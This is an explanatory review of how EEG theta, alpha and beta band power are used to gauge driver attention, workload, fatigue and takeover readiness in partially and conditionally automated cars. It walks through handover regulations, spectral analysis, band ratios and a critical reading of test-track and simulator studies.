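# EEG band power as a measure of driver attention, workload and takeover readiness in conditionally automated cars

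## What the driver must do in a conditionally automated car, and how EEG band power is measured

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers who study automated driving use it to estimate how alert the person in the driver's seat is, how hard they are working mentally, and whether they could take control of the car at short notice. The recording is often summarised as band power, the strength of the signal within a range of frequencies. The relevant bands are theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second, or hertz), alpha (about 8 to 12 Hz) and beta (about 13 to 30 Hz).

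While a person drives, their steering and braking reveal a good deal about their attention. Once the car drives itself, that evidence is no longer available. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* (Lohani, Payne and Strayer, 2019) gives this as a main reason for using physiological signals such as EEG. Self-reports are a poor substitute. In one three-hour drive cited in the review, participants reported at the end that their vigilance had improved, while their heart rate and EEG indicated poor vigilance.

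### The driver's duty at Level 2 and Level 3

The engineering body SAE defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. For the driver, the important difference is between Level 2, partial automation, and Level 3, conditional automation. At both levels the car steers and controls its speed. According to a chart from SAE (2022), a Level 2 driver must constantly supervise the system and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it, while a Level 3 driver must drive when the system requests it.

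A Level 3 driver may stop watching the road. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, the human has no obligation to monitor the traffic or the system's performance while the feature is on, but a licensed driver must always be available to resume driving. J3016's term for this person is the "fallback-ready user". According to the definition reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, such a person must be receptive to a request to intervene and respond in good time. Being receptive is much less demanding than being attentive, since someone can be receptive to a ringing phone without looking at it.

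Responsibility for driving changes at the same boundary. Under United Nations Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance systems, the system assists the driver, who remains responsible for control throughout. A Level 3 system performs the driving task in the driver's place.

Many experiments put participants in a simulated or real Level 3 car but tell them to keep watching the road, which is a Level 2 driver's job. There are good practical reasons for this. On a test track, somebody has to be ready for trouble, and reading or watching a film adds eye movements and a second task, whose effects the experimenter must then separate from those of the automation. But the EEG then shows the effect of monitoring an automated car, and the result may not apply to someone who has spent twenty minutes answering e-mail, as Level 3 permits. The instructions to participants therefore matter as much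 as the level of the car when interpreting each study.

### From automated drive to manual control

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the handover step by step for one kind of Level 3 system, the automated lane keeping system, which drives the car on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. Its first version limited the speed to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but a system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself when it has to bring the car to a safe stop.

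The drive begins with a deliberate action by the driver, and the system may switch on only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available, and if the road and the weather are suitable. From then on the car does the driving and must recognise for itself every situation in which it has to hand control back. The signal for this is the takeover request, or "transition demand" in the regulation's wording. Its timing depends on the cause:

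- Before an event known in advance, such as the planned motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop short of it if nobody responds.
- Before an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the request must come as soon as the car detects it.
- After a failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation's requirements, the request must come immediately.

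A takeover request combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. When it starts, whatever the driver was watching on the car's own screens shuts off. The warning must escalate within four seconds and, if the car is moving, include a signal the driver can feel. The car keeps driving itself throughout. The driver can end the request by steering, or by braking or accelerating with hands on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, based on head direction or on gaze towards the road or mirrors.

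If the driver does not take over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², switches on its hazard lights and stops. It must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the takeover request before doing this, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may begin at once. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

Researchers call the driver's response in this interval takeover performance. They measure its speed (takeover time) and its quality, for instance how hard the driver brakes or how close the car comes to an obstacle. A fast response can still be a poor one, since a startled driver may have both hands on the wheel within two seconds without knowing what is in the next lane.

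The regulation also requires the car to check, before any takeover request, that the driver is available to respond. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unfastens the belt, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples of these signs are an input to a control that only the driver uses, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body. If there are fewer than two signs in that period, the car must warn the driver immediately, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

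These checks test whether the driver is present and shows basic responsiveness. They set no threshold for alertness or workload, and the examples don't include brain activity. They can also be slow. If a driver falls asleep just after giving two signs of availability, then on the slowest timetable the text allows, 45 seconds pass before the takeover request and at least ten more before the car begins to stop. A measure that could detect the decline earlier would be useful, which is the practical argument for looking at EEG.

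In late 2026, conditionally automated cars are rare on public roads, and rarer in Europe and the United States than they were a year earlier. In February, only Mercedes-Benz and BMW offered conditional automation (Level 3), according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. By November, both companies were leaving Level 3 for the time being, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. Their systems worked only on motorways, at up to 60 km/h for BMW and 95 km/h for Mercedes-Benz. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to high cost and too few situations in which drivers could use the systems.

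China's industry ministry, by contrast, approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025. One of them, BAIC's Arcfox AlphaS, has been running since January as a pilot fleet on designated routes such as the Beijing Daxing Airport Expressway. The fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Other makers are at an earlier stage. BYD has permission for Level 3 road tests at motorway speed (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026), and General Motors has announced an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026). Level 2 is much more common. Xinhua quotes an official figure of 70.5% of new passenger cars in China by July 2026. This difference helps explain why so much of the EEG evidence from real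 roads comes from partial automation.

### Vigilance, workload, fatigue, sleepiness and readiness

"Driver state" covers several conditions that people often treat as one, and an EEG result means little unless the reader knows which of them the experiment changed.

Vigilance is the ability to sustain attention over time and respond to rare events. Supervising a Level 2 car on an empty motorway is almost purely a test of vigilance, because nothing happens for long stretches and then a critical event may occur without warning.

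Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their tasks take up. In *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, a driving-simulator study, Nilsson, Bärgman and colleagues (2022) distinguish workload from demand, which is what the task imposes. Load is the person's response to that demand, so a novice and a veteran on the same slip road face the same demand but have very different loads. They also object to treating load as a single quantity, because it includes attention, working memory, monitoring one's own errors and suppressing wrong responses, and because the bodily measures that correlate with load are mostly independent of one another. On that view, no single signal, from the brain or elsewhere, should be expected to measure workload.

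Passive fatigue comes from long, monotonous, undemanding activity, while active fatigue comes from prolonged hard work. Both can degrade performance, but, as Nilsson and colleagues point out, they have different mechanisms and remedies. Automated driving is likely to cause passive fatigue because it takes away nearly everything the driver had to do.

Sleepiness is the pressure to fall asleep, which depends mainly on time awake and time of day. Monotony makes sleepiness easier to notice and harder to resist, so sleepiness and passive fatigue often occur together in simulator sessions after lunch. They are still separate states, and an hour of automated motorway driving can dull a well-rested driver without bringing them close to sleep. A conversation may be enough to restore that driver, but someone who has been up all night needs to sleep.

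Readiness is the driver's ability, before any takeover request, to resume control safely if asked. Unlike all the others, it concerns something that has not happened. A person engrossed in a film is wide awake but may be poorly prepared to steer. Lohani and colleagues cite evidence that distracted people in a self-driving vehicle take longer to gain control after the automation switches off than people who had been driving manually. The standards do not settle how ready a driver must be. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a specification for Level 2, gives requirements and guidelines but no technical thresholds. In practice, the only way to find out whether a driver was ready is to issue a takeover request and observe the response.

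To interpret the EEG, researchers set it beside other measures of the same driver. Four of them recur:

- NASA-TLX is a questionnaire in which people rate the workload of a task on six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration.
- The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale is a self-rating of sleepiness from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep).
- In a detection response task the driver presses a button at each of a long series of lights or vibrations, and slower responses usually mean less spare capacity.
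- PERCLOS is a camera-based measure of how far or how often the eyes are closed, which researchers use to detect drowsiness.

None of these can serve as a ground truth for judging EEG. In the detection response task, for example, extra mental load reliably slows responses to repeated artificial signals, yet Nilsson and colleagues cite work in which it did not slow drivers' responses to a car ahead that braked unexpectedly. One explanation is that load impairs the parts of driving that need deliberate control but not practised, automatic reactions. If so, slow button presses indicate reduced spare capacity but are a rather weak predictor of what a driver would do in an emergency. A takeover, which few people have practised, probably needs more deliberate control than braking does, but that is an untested guess.

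### From scalp voltage to band power

The EEG signal comes mainly from pyramidal cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. These cells lie side by side at right angles to the skull. When many of them receive input together, their small electrical potentials add up, and electrodes on the scalp can pick up the sum as a voltage of some tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt). Electrode positions have standard names, such as Fz on the midline at the front of the head and Pz on the midline towards the back. To record at Fz, an amplifier samples the difference in voltage between Fz and a reference electrode, often behind an ear, several hundred times a second.

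Next, a filter typically removes slow drifts below about 0.5 or 1 Hz, which come from sweat and cable movement, and fast activity above about 40 Hz, including interference from the mains supply.

Filters cannot remove all the signals that come from outside the brain, because some fall within the bands of interest. A blink produces a deflection at the forehead several times larger than the EEG, and part of its energy extends into theta. Tense muscles in the jaw, forehead and neck add power across a broad range that includes beta. Many laboratories use independent component analysis, which splits the recording into statistically independent components. The researcher removes the components that look like blinks or muscle activity, reconstructs the signal from the rest, and discards segments that still contain extreme voltages. Removing these artefacts matters more in a car than in a quiet laboratory,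 because a person who is steering moves and looks around differently from one who is sitting back. Artefacts left over from these movements are one possible cause of disagreement between studies.

The analyst then cuts the cleaned signal into short segments, commonly of one to four seconds and often overlapping, because brain rhythms vary over a drive and are steadier within a short segment. Longer segments separate frequencies more finely. A segment of T seconds gives one value every 1/T Hz, so two seconds of signal give values at 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 Hz and so on. The analyst usually fades each segment out towards both ends before the next step, so that the abrupt cuts do not add false frequencies.

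The Fourier transform turns each segment from a series of voltages over time into a set of strengths by frequency. For a segment of N samples x₀, x₁, …, x₍N₋₁₎ it computes, for each frequency number k,

X(k) = Σ xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

The discrete Fourier transform multiplies the segment by a sine wave and a cosine wave of one frequency and adds up the products. The products accumulate if the segment contains a rhythm at that frequency and largely cancel if it doesn't. The squared size of the result, |X(k)|², is proportional to the power at that frequency. Because of the squaring, doubling a wave's amplitude quadruples its power. A pure 10 Hz wave with a peak of 10 microvolts has a power of 10²/2 = 50 µV², and the same wave with a peak of 20 microvolts has a power of 200 µV².

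A single segment gives a noisy estimate, so the analyst averages the spectra of many segments from the same part of the drive. Finally, the analyst averages (or adds up) the values within each band. With two-second segments and limits of 4 and 8 Hz, theta power is the average of nine values. The band limits are conventions. Nilsson and colleagues give theta as 4 to 7 Hz and beta as 15 to 30 Hz, and note that the ranges differ between studies.

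Researchers then report the outcome in one of three forms. Absolute power is the computed value, in µV² (or µV² per hertz). It varies a great deal between people for reasons unrelated to their mental state, such as skull thickness, so comparisons within one person are much safer than comparisons between people. Relative power is the power in one band divided by total power. It cancels out differences in overall signal strength, but when one band's share rises, the combined share of the others has to fall. The total also includes aperiodic activity, which is not a rhythm and whose power falls smoothly as frequency increases.

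The third form, decibels, expresses power as a logarithmic change from a reference such as a resting baseline or a manual drive:

change in dB = 10 · log₁₀(P / P_reference).

A doubling of power is about +3 dB, a halving is about −3 dB, and no change is 0 dB. The logarithm also reduces the influence of the few very high values that would otherwise dominate an average. A change in one band's decibel value does not affect the values for the other bands, as it would with relative power.

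### The usual readings of theta, alpha and beta

Frontal theta, typically measured at Fz, rises with mental effort, which is one of the better supported findings in the field. But theta isn't a measure of workload alone, because it also rises with sleepiness, with fatigue after prolonged mental work, and briefly after a surprise. Nilsson and colleagues describe an account that would explain all these cases, in which theta reflects a need for cognitive control. That need arises when a task is hard, and also when a tired person is trying to pay attention and failing. If this account is right, theta is inherently ambiguous. More theta late in an automated drive could mean that the driver is working hard at monitoring, struggling to stay awake, or quite possibly both.

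Parietal alpha, typically measured at Pz, rises as attention withdraws from the outside world. Lohani and colleagues list lower alpha as a sign of workload and higher alpha as a sign of drowsiness and attentional withdrawal, though they note that findings for higher alpha are mixed. They also cite an autonomous driving experiment in which alpha was higher when people were relaxed than when they were engaged.

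Newer theories hold that alpha tends to increase over sensory areas that the current task does not need and to decrease over those it does, whereas researchers used to think alpha reflected an idling brain. Different sources of workload can therefore move alpha in opposite directions. In the driving studies that Nilsson and colleagues survey, giving drivers an extra cognitive task raised both alpha and theta, while making the driving itself harder lowered alpha and had mixed effects on theta. A driver doing mental arithmetic is busy with something other than the road, so alpha may be a better guide to where attention is directed than to how much of it is in use.

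Alpha power is hard to interpret for two other reasons. It rises sharply when people close their eyes, whatever their state of mind. It also rises with sleepiness only until sleep begins, when it fades and slower activity, including theta, replaces it. A fall in alpha can therefore accompany either renewed attention or the first seconds of sleep.

Beta has the least settled interpretation of the three bands. Some researchers take it as a sign of alertness, which should decline as a driver grows drowsy. Others take it as a sign of effort, which should rise with demand. The two interpretations lead to similar predictions for busy manual driving, but different ones for a sleepy driver who is straining to stay awake, because that driver is low on alertness and high on effort. Muscle activity adds to the ambiguity, since the signal from a clenched jaw can be mistaken for mental engagement.

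### Three ratios and a worked example

Each band is ambiguous alone, so researchers often combine bands into a ratio. Three such ratios are common in driving research, and each began with a different purpose.

The theta-alpha ratio, called the task load index in some papers, is frontal theta divided by parietal alpha. Effort should raise frontal theta and lower parietal alpha, so the ratio should respond to workload more strongly than either band alone. Lohani and colleagues trace its use to research on pilots' workload and say that its application to driving is debated.

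The ratio beta/(alpha + theta) is called the engagement index. Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center published it in 1995. They had people perform a set of computer tasks, one of which switched between manual and automatic control based on an EEG index. They compared several candidate indices to see which worked best for controlling the switching.

The ratio (theta + alpha)/beta comes from research on driver fatigue, where slower activity is thought to increase relative to faster activity as a person tires. In 2009, Budi Jap and colleagues compared it with three similar ratios during monotonous simulated driving.

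The fatigue ratio is the reciprocal of the engagement index when both use the same electrodes and bands. A fall in engagement in one paper and a rise in the fatigue ratio in another may therefore be the same finding, and it would be a mistake to count them as two kinds of evidence.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can affect a result. Suppose a driver's theta, alpha and beta power are 4, 4 and 2 units in manual driving and 4, 6 and 2 units in automated driving. For simplicity, suppose also that the values are the same at Fz and Pz and that the three bands make up the whole signal.

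| Measure | Manual | Automated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theta power | 4 | 4 |
| Alpha power | 4 | 6 |
| Beta power | 2 | 2 |
| Total power | 10 | 12 |
| Relative theta | 40% | 33% |
| Relative alpha | 40% | 50% |
| Relative beta | 20% | 17% |
| Theta/alpha | 1 | 0.67 |
| Beta/(alpha + theta) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| (Theta + alpha)/beta | 4 | 5 |

Alpha rose by half, which is 10 · log₁₀(6/4) = 1.76 dB, while theta and beta stayed at 0 dB. Yet every measure in the lower part of the table changed. A researcher using relative power could report that theta fell under automation and conclude that the driver was making less effort. The theta-alpha ratio would support that conclusion, the engagement index would suggest a less engaged driver, and the fatigue ratio would suggest a more tired one. These findings agree because they all come from the same rise in alpha, which might mean only that the driver's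 eyes were closed a little more often.

The value of a ratio also depends on whether band power is summed over the band or averaged per hertz, which papers do not always make clear. The table gives sums. Beta, at 13 to 30 Hz, is 17 Hz wide, while theta and alpha are each 4 Hz wide, so the manual values per hertz are 1 for theta, 1 for alpha and about 0.12 for beta. The fatigue ratio for the same manual drive is then 17 instead of 4. It still rises by 25% under automation, but comparing raw values or reusing a warning threshold across papers that calculate band power differently would cause large errors.

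A ratio can hide a change as well as exaggerate one. If the driver had become drowsy during the automated drive and theta had risen from 4 to 6 along with alpha, the theta-alpha ratio would still be 1, even though power in both bands had increased by half.

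## A test-track comparison of manual, Level 2 and Level 3 driving

Most EEG research on automated driving takes place in simulators, where a lapse of attention cannot hurt anyone. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, compared manual, partially automated (Level 2) and conditionally automated (Level 3) driving on a closed test track near Stuttgart. They recorded EEG from 23 people who had never used an automated car, and found less theta power and more alpha power at Level 3 than in manual driving. They concluded that Level 3 leaves drivers underloaded and tired.

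*From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, describes the set-up more fully and reports how the brains of 30 people responded to sounds. It cites the band-power paper for the sleepiness scores, so the two papers almost certainly draw on the same rides and should not count as independent evidence.

### Three rides in one car

The car, a prototype based on the VW Golf, used GPS to follow a loop of about 2 km on the landing strip of a former military airport. A safety driver sat in the passenger seat. Each participant took three rides of about 17 minutes each, in an order that varied between participants so that tiredness late in the session would not affect the results for one driving mode more than the others. Before each ride, a video explained what the car could do and what the participant had to do.

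| Ride | Instruction to the participant | Events during the ride |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Drive at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the curves | None |
| Level 2 | Supervise the system constantly and intervene if it fails | After about seven minutes, the car drifted slowly to the right |
| Level 3 | Relax and enjoy the ride; the car will ask in advance if you need to take over | None, and no takeover request |

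The car followed the same path at the same speed in both automated rides, which differed in only two ways. Participants believed they had different responsibilities, and the safety driver triggered a drift seven minutes into the Level 2 ride. The drift might have made participants more alert, so differences between the rides may not be due to the role alone. Six of the 30 participants failed to detect the drift, and the safety driver steered back for them.

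The researchers gave participants no film, e-mail or other task during the Level 3 ride, so it left out much of what people would use Level 3 for. They also did not track eye movements, so it is unclear how much anyone watched the road. During all three rides, participants heard a short sound through headphones about every second and a half and knew they could ignore it.

The team recorded from 32 electrodes and calculated relative theta and alpha power (each band's share of total power) at Fz. At the end of each ride, participants manually drove the car back to the starting point and filled in the NASA-TLX and the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale.

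### Level 3 against manual driving, and the missing contrast with Level 2

All four measures differed significantly between Level 3 and manual driving:

| Measure | Level 3 compared with manual | Cohen's d | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative theta at Fz | 0.013 lower | 0.246 | .010 |
| Relative alpha at Fz | 0.028 higher | 0.405 | .016 |
| NASA-TLX | 14.0 points lower | 0.688 | .002 |
| Karolinska Sleepiness Scale | 0.83 points higher | 0.407 | .039 |

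Cohen's d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the driving mode had no effect.

Theta's share of total power was 1.3 percentage points lower at Level 3 than in manual driving, and alpha's was 2.8 points higher. These shifts are small compared with the differences between people. If the values roughly follow a normal distribution, a random alpha value from the Level 3 rides would exceed a random one from the manual rides about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A random theta value from the manual rides would exceed one from the Level 3 rides about 57% of the time. A warning system that compared a driver with a general norm would therefore make many mistakes.

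Figalová and colleagues report only one significant difference between Level 3 and Level 2, a NASA-TLX score 11.0 points lower at Level 3 (d = 0.537). The significant differences in theta, alpha and sleepiness are all in comparisons with manual driving. The abstract gives the impression that Level 3 differed from Level 2 in the same way as it did from manual driving, because it describes lower workload and greater sleepiness at Level 3 than in both other rides and cites the questionnaires and the EEG together.

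They also found no significant EEG difference between Level 2 and manual driving, in line with the null results from motorways in Utah. The true values for Level 2 could still lie anywhere between those for manual and Level 3 driving, so this result does not show that Level 2 is equivalent to manual driving. The claim that underload is "further pronounced" at Level 3 compared with Level 2 therefore rests on what participants said.

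In the larger sample, participants rated mental demand at an average of 6.8 in manual driving, 7.4 at Level 2 and 3.8 at Level 3. They found supervising the car about as demanding as driving it, and the demand fell only when they believed they could stop supervising. Frustration was also higher at Level 2 than at Level 3, perhaps partly because of the drift.

The EEG results appear to come from 22 people, one fewer than the 23 the paper reports. When each of n people takes three rides, the error degrees of freedom (the second number in the brackets after F) equal 2 × (n − 1). For theta and alpha they are 42, so n = 22. The questionnaire statistics give n = 23, after allowing for the correction the team applied to them. A recording failure would explain the gap, and the team mentions losing one participant's data for one ride.

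### Underload, fatigue or relaxation?

Figalová and colleagues interpret frontal theta as a sign of mental workload and frontal alpha as a sign of fatigue, and conclude that drivers at Level 3 had a lower workload and were more fatigued. The questionnaire results support both conclusions, which are also consistent with each other because underload can lead to passive fatigue.

Underload is the easier conclusion to accept. The car had taken over the whole task, and participants rated the ride as less demanding.

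The evidence for fatigue is weaker. Alpha also rises with relaxation and with closed eyes, and the instruction to relax made both more likely. The team reports one average per ride, so the results don't show whether alpha climbed over the 17 minutes, as it should if fatigue was building up. Theta fell, but it should have risen if drivers were fighting sleep. Lower theta, higher alpha and a rise of less than one point in sleepiness look more like relaxation, perhaps with mild drowsiness, than serious fatigue.

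Head and eye movements during steering could also have made theta look higher in the manual ride. The team used independent component analysis to remove artefacts, but some may have remained.

The experiment did not test takeover readiness, because the car never issued a takeover request. The drivers with the most alpha might or might not have been slower to take over than the others. All the drivers drove back manually after each ride, but the team reports no measure of how well they drove.

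### How much of the fall in theta could come from alpha?

Another problem with the theta result is that relative power measures each band's share of the total, so a change in one band can look like a change in another. Sandre and Troller-Renfree (2026) warn of this in *Power struggles*, a commentary on EEG research with children. The same problem affects alpha. In simulations for *Decomposing the role of alpha oscillations during brain maturation* (2022), relative alpha changed when the researchers altered other bands or the aperiodic activity, even though they held true alpha constant.

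Suppose that alpha was the only band whose absolute power differed between the manual and Level 3 rides. Let a be alpha's share of total power and t be theta's. The power outside alpha is then 1 − a of the total. Theta makes up a fixed fraction of that remainder, s, because nothing outside alpha has changed. So

t = s · (1 − a), and therefore Δt = −s · Δa.

Putting in the two reported differences gives

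−0.013 = −s × 0.028, so s = 0.013 / 0.028 ≈ 0.46.

If theta made up about 46% of the power outside alpha, the rise in alpha's share would account for the whole fall in theta's share. For example, a driver might have 20% alpha and 37.1% theta in the manual ride, which makes theta 46.4% of the remaining 80%. If absolute alpha power rises by 18% at Level 3 and absolute power in theta and the other bands stays the same, alpha's share rises to 22.8% and theta's falls to 35.8%. These shifts match the ones the team observed.

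Whether 46% is realistic depends on the frequency range used to calculate total power. Figalová and colleagues filtered the signal to between 0.5 and 30 Hz, but they do not state the range they used for total power. An artificial signal with no rhythms and with power proportional to 1/f, where f is frequency, gives a rough guide. If total power covers 4 to 30 Hz, theta makes up 43% of this signal's non-alpha power, and the rise in alpha would explain nearly all of the fall in theta. If it covers 0.5 to 30 Hz, the additional slow activity reduces theta's share to 19%, and alpha would explain about 40% of the fall. Real spectra differ from this one, partly because they contain rhythms, so neither figure is an estimate for these drivers.

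The fall in theta's share is too small to explain the rise in alpha's. A fall of 1.3 points can add at most 1.3 points to the other bands combined, which is less than half of alpha's rise. Something besides theta must have changed, and the simplest explanation is that alpha itself increased. The fall in theta may also be partly real, but it does not count as separate evidence until someone reports the same data as absolute power.

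### The response to unexpected sounds

The sounds in the headphones allow a different kind of EEG measure, the P3a. This is a small positive voltage that appears over the front of the head about 300 milliseconds after an unexpected sound, and researchers interpret it as a sign that the sound has involuntarily drawn attention. A single response is too small to see among the ongoing brain activity, so they average the recordings that follow many sounds. Averaging reduces the unrelated activity by a factor of the square root of the number of sounds while preserving the response.

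In each ride, participants heard one beep 450 times, another beep 90 times, and 90 environmental sounds, such as laughter, animal noises or a helicopter. Figalová and colleagues subtracted the average response to the common beep from the average response to the environmental sounds. They then took the mean voltage over about 50 milliseconds around the peak, at Fz and two neighbouring electrodes.

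The P3a was largest in manual driving, at 1.44 microvolts, compared with 1.05 at Level 2 and 0.92 at Level 3. Both automated rides differed significantly from the manual one (p = .045 for Level 2 and .011 for Level 3). The researchers had expected a P3a of similar size in manual and Level 2 driving and a larger one at Level 3, because they reasoned that a driver with less to do has more capacity left for irrelevant sounds.

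The team favors the explanation that people withdraw attention from their surroundings when the car is driving. A person who is driving has to keep track of what is happening outside, partly by listening, and has less reason to listen when the car does the driving.

*Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving* (Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) supports this account. Nine people manually drove a monotonous simulated motorway for 20 minutes, twice a day for five days. A tone sounded occasionally, and the driver reported whether their mind had been on the driving. When it had wandered, parietal alpha was higher in the ten seconds before the tone, and the P3a to the tone was smaller. The same combination appeared on the test track at Level 3.

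Frontal theta did not change significantly with mind wandering. Baldwin and colleagues measured it in decibels, so a change in alpha could not affect it. If they had used relative power and alpha had also risen at Fz, theta would have appeared to fall. According to *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (2024), a review by Kam and colleagues proposed that both theta and alpha rise during mind wandering. Lower theta is therefore not a recognised sign of mind wandering.

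The P3a also shrinks when the main task leaves a person less capacity for other sounds, and this interpretation leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. Van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues (2018) relied on this effect in *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving*, a desktop simulator study of 18 students. The P3a averaged 10.3 microvolts when the simulated car was stationary, 7.8 when it drove itself and 6.2 when the student drove. They inferred that automated driving takes up some capacity and manual driving more.

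On the test track the result was reversed, with a smaller P3a in automated than in manual driving. By the same logic, automated driving would be the harder task. This is plausible for Level 2, since watching an unfamiliar system for faults may take effort, but hard to believe for Level 3, which participants rated as easy. The P3a could have shrunk because of effort at Level 2 and disengagement at Level 3. Figalová and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate withdrawn attention from competition for capacity. They add that the novelty of a first automated ride may have drawn attention away from the sounds.

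They attribute the conflict with the simulator results mainly to the difference between a simulator and a real car, but the instructions may matter just as much. Van der Heiden and colleagues told their students to stay focused on the screen and keep their hands on the wheel during the automated drive, which was a video. The test-track participants were told they could relax at Level 3.

Even if attention to irrelevant sounds falls when the car is driving, a driver might still respond promptly to a takeover request. In the simulator, half of the students had to press a button whenever they heard a particular tone. They took an average of 551 milliseconds in the automated drive and 545 in the stationary car, with no significant effect of driving mode, although the P3a to irrelevant sounds was clearly smaller in the automated drive. With only nine people, a modest slowing could have gone undetected.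 But a takeover request, like that tone, is a sound the driver knows they must act on, so a weak response to an irrelevant sound, such as a helicopter in the headphones, is poor evidence that they would miss the request.

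## Hour-long simulator drives: how the bands change with time

The test-track results left open whether alpha power rises as an automated drive goes on. Two teams have examined this by dividing an hour in a driving simulator into six ten-minute blocks. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) compared manual driving with partial automation (Level 2) and found more alpha, beta and theta power with automation, and a rise in all three over the hour. *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reported higher alpha power after about 40 minutes of monotonous automated driving and proposed a threshold above which a driver counts as fatigued. *Mind the road* provides much stronger evidence. The fatigue threshold is poorly designed because it separates people in automated cars from people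 driving manually, whatever state they are in.

### Two hours on a dark road

Scanlon and colleagues tested 28 people, with an average age of 26.6, at a Fraunhofer research institute in Oldenburg. Each person completed a one-hour manual drive and a one-hour automated drive, with a break of about four minutes in between. The order varied between participants. The screens showed a road at night with 80 to 100 metres of visibility and no scenery.

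The simulator held the speed at 80 km/h in both drives, so drivers only had to steer in the manual drive. Gusts of wind pushed the car sideways every 12 to 15 seconds, and a driver who did nothing could hit a parked car. In the automated drive, the car corrected for the wind and the driver had to monitor the car, as in Level 2 automation.

Both drives included a hazard-detection task. A white car appeared at the roadside every four to six seconds. Most were parked clear of the road, but 12 to 15% stuck out into the lane, and participants had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one of these. They had to judge about 700 cars an hour, so they could not ignore the road for long.

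Participants wore a standard 24-electrode EEG cap together with the trEEGrid, a flexible ten-channel patch that sticks to the skin around one ear and on the forehead. The patch has no electrodes under the hair, so the researchers combined its channels to approximate the standard positions. They measured alpha at P4, to the right of Pz. They measured theta and beta at Fz on the cap and in the middle of the forehead on the patch. They reported absolute power in decibels, not relative power. They lost one participant's data to a timing fault, which left 27 participants.

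### More power in every band

Alpha power measured with the cap was 1.91 dB higher in the automated drive, or 55% higher (10^0.191 = 1.55). The table gives this and the other differences, all of them statistically significant. The comparisons between the last and first blocks use the average of the two drives.

| Band | Automated vs manual, cap | Automated vs manual, grid | Last block vs first, cap | Last block vs first, grid |
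| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha | 1.91 dB (+55%) | 1.24 dB (+33%) | 1.33 dB (+36%) | 1.02 dB (+26%) |
| Beta | 0.69 dB (+17%) | 1.18 dB (+31%) | 0.65 dB (+16%) | 0.73 dB (+18%) |
| Theta | 0.55 dB (+14%) | 1.14 dB (+30%) | 1.09 dB (+29%) | 0.79 dB (+20%) |

In the EEG cap recordings, automation raised alpha far more than the other two bands, as expected if drivers withdrew some attention from the road. Theta was also higher in the automated drive, the opposite of the test-track result.

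In the grid results, by contrast, automation raised all three bands by almost the same amount, between 1.14 and 1.24 dB. A stronger rhythm should add power mainly in its own band, so a near-equal rise looks more like an upward shift of the whole spectrum, which could come from aperiodic activity, muscle tension or worse electrode contact. Scanlon and colleagues did not separate rhythms from aperiodic activity, so their claim that both systems recorded the same effects holds for the direction of the changes but not for their pattern.

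Closed eyes are another possible cause of the higher alpha. PERCLOS averaged 0.05 in the first block of the automated drive and 0.11 in the last, compared with 0.019 and 0.034 in the manual drive. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose alpha is k times as strong with the eyes shut as with them open, and a driver's eyes are shut for a proportion f of the time. Average alpha is then 1 + f(k − 1) times its eyes-open level. Over the whole hour, PERCLOS averaged about 0.08 in the automated drive and 0.03 in the manual one. If we treat these values as f, and alpha is five times as strong with the eyes shut, the ratio between the drives is

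(1 + 0.08 × 4) / (1 + 0.03 × 4) = 1.32 / 1.12 ≈ 1.18.

Eye closure would then account for an 18% difference in alpha. For it to account for the full 55%, alpha would have to be about 17 times as strong with the eyes shut as with them open, more than most people show. So eye closure probably explains only part of the difference.

Scanlon and colleagues favour the interpretation that beta rose because drivers made more effort to stay alert as they tired. Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity*, report an apparently opposite result, with relative beta power falling after 50 minutes of conditionally automated (Level 3) driving in a simulator with nothing else to do. Most participants (80%) experienced signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake.

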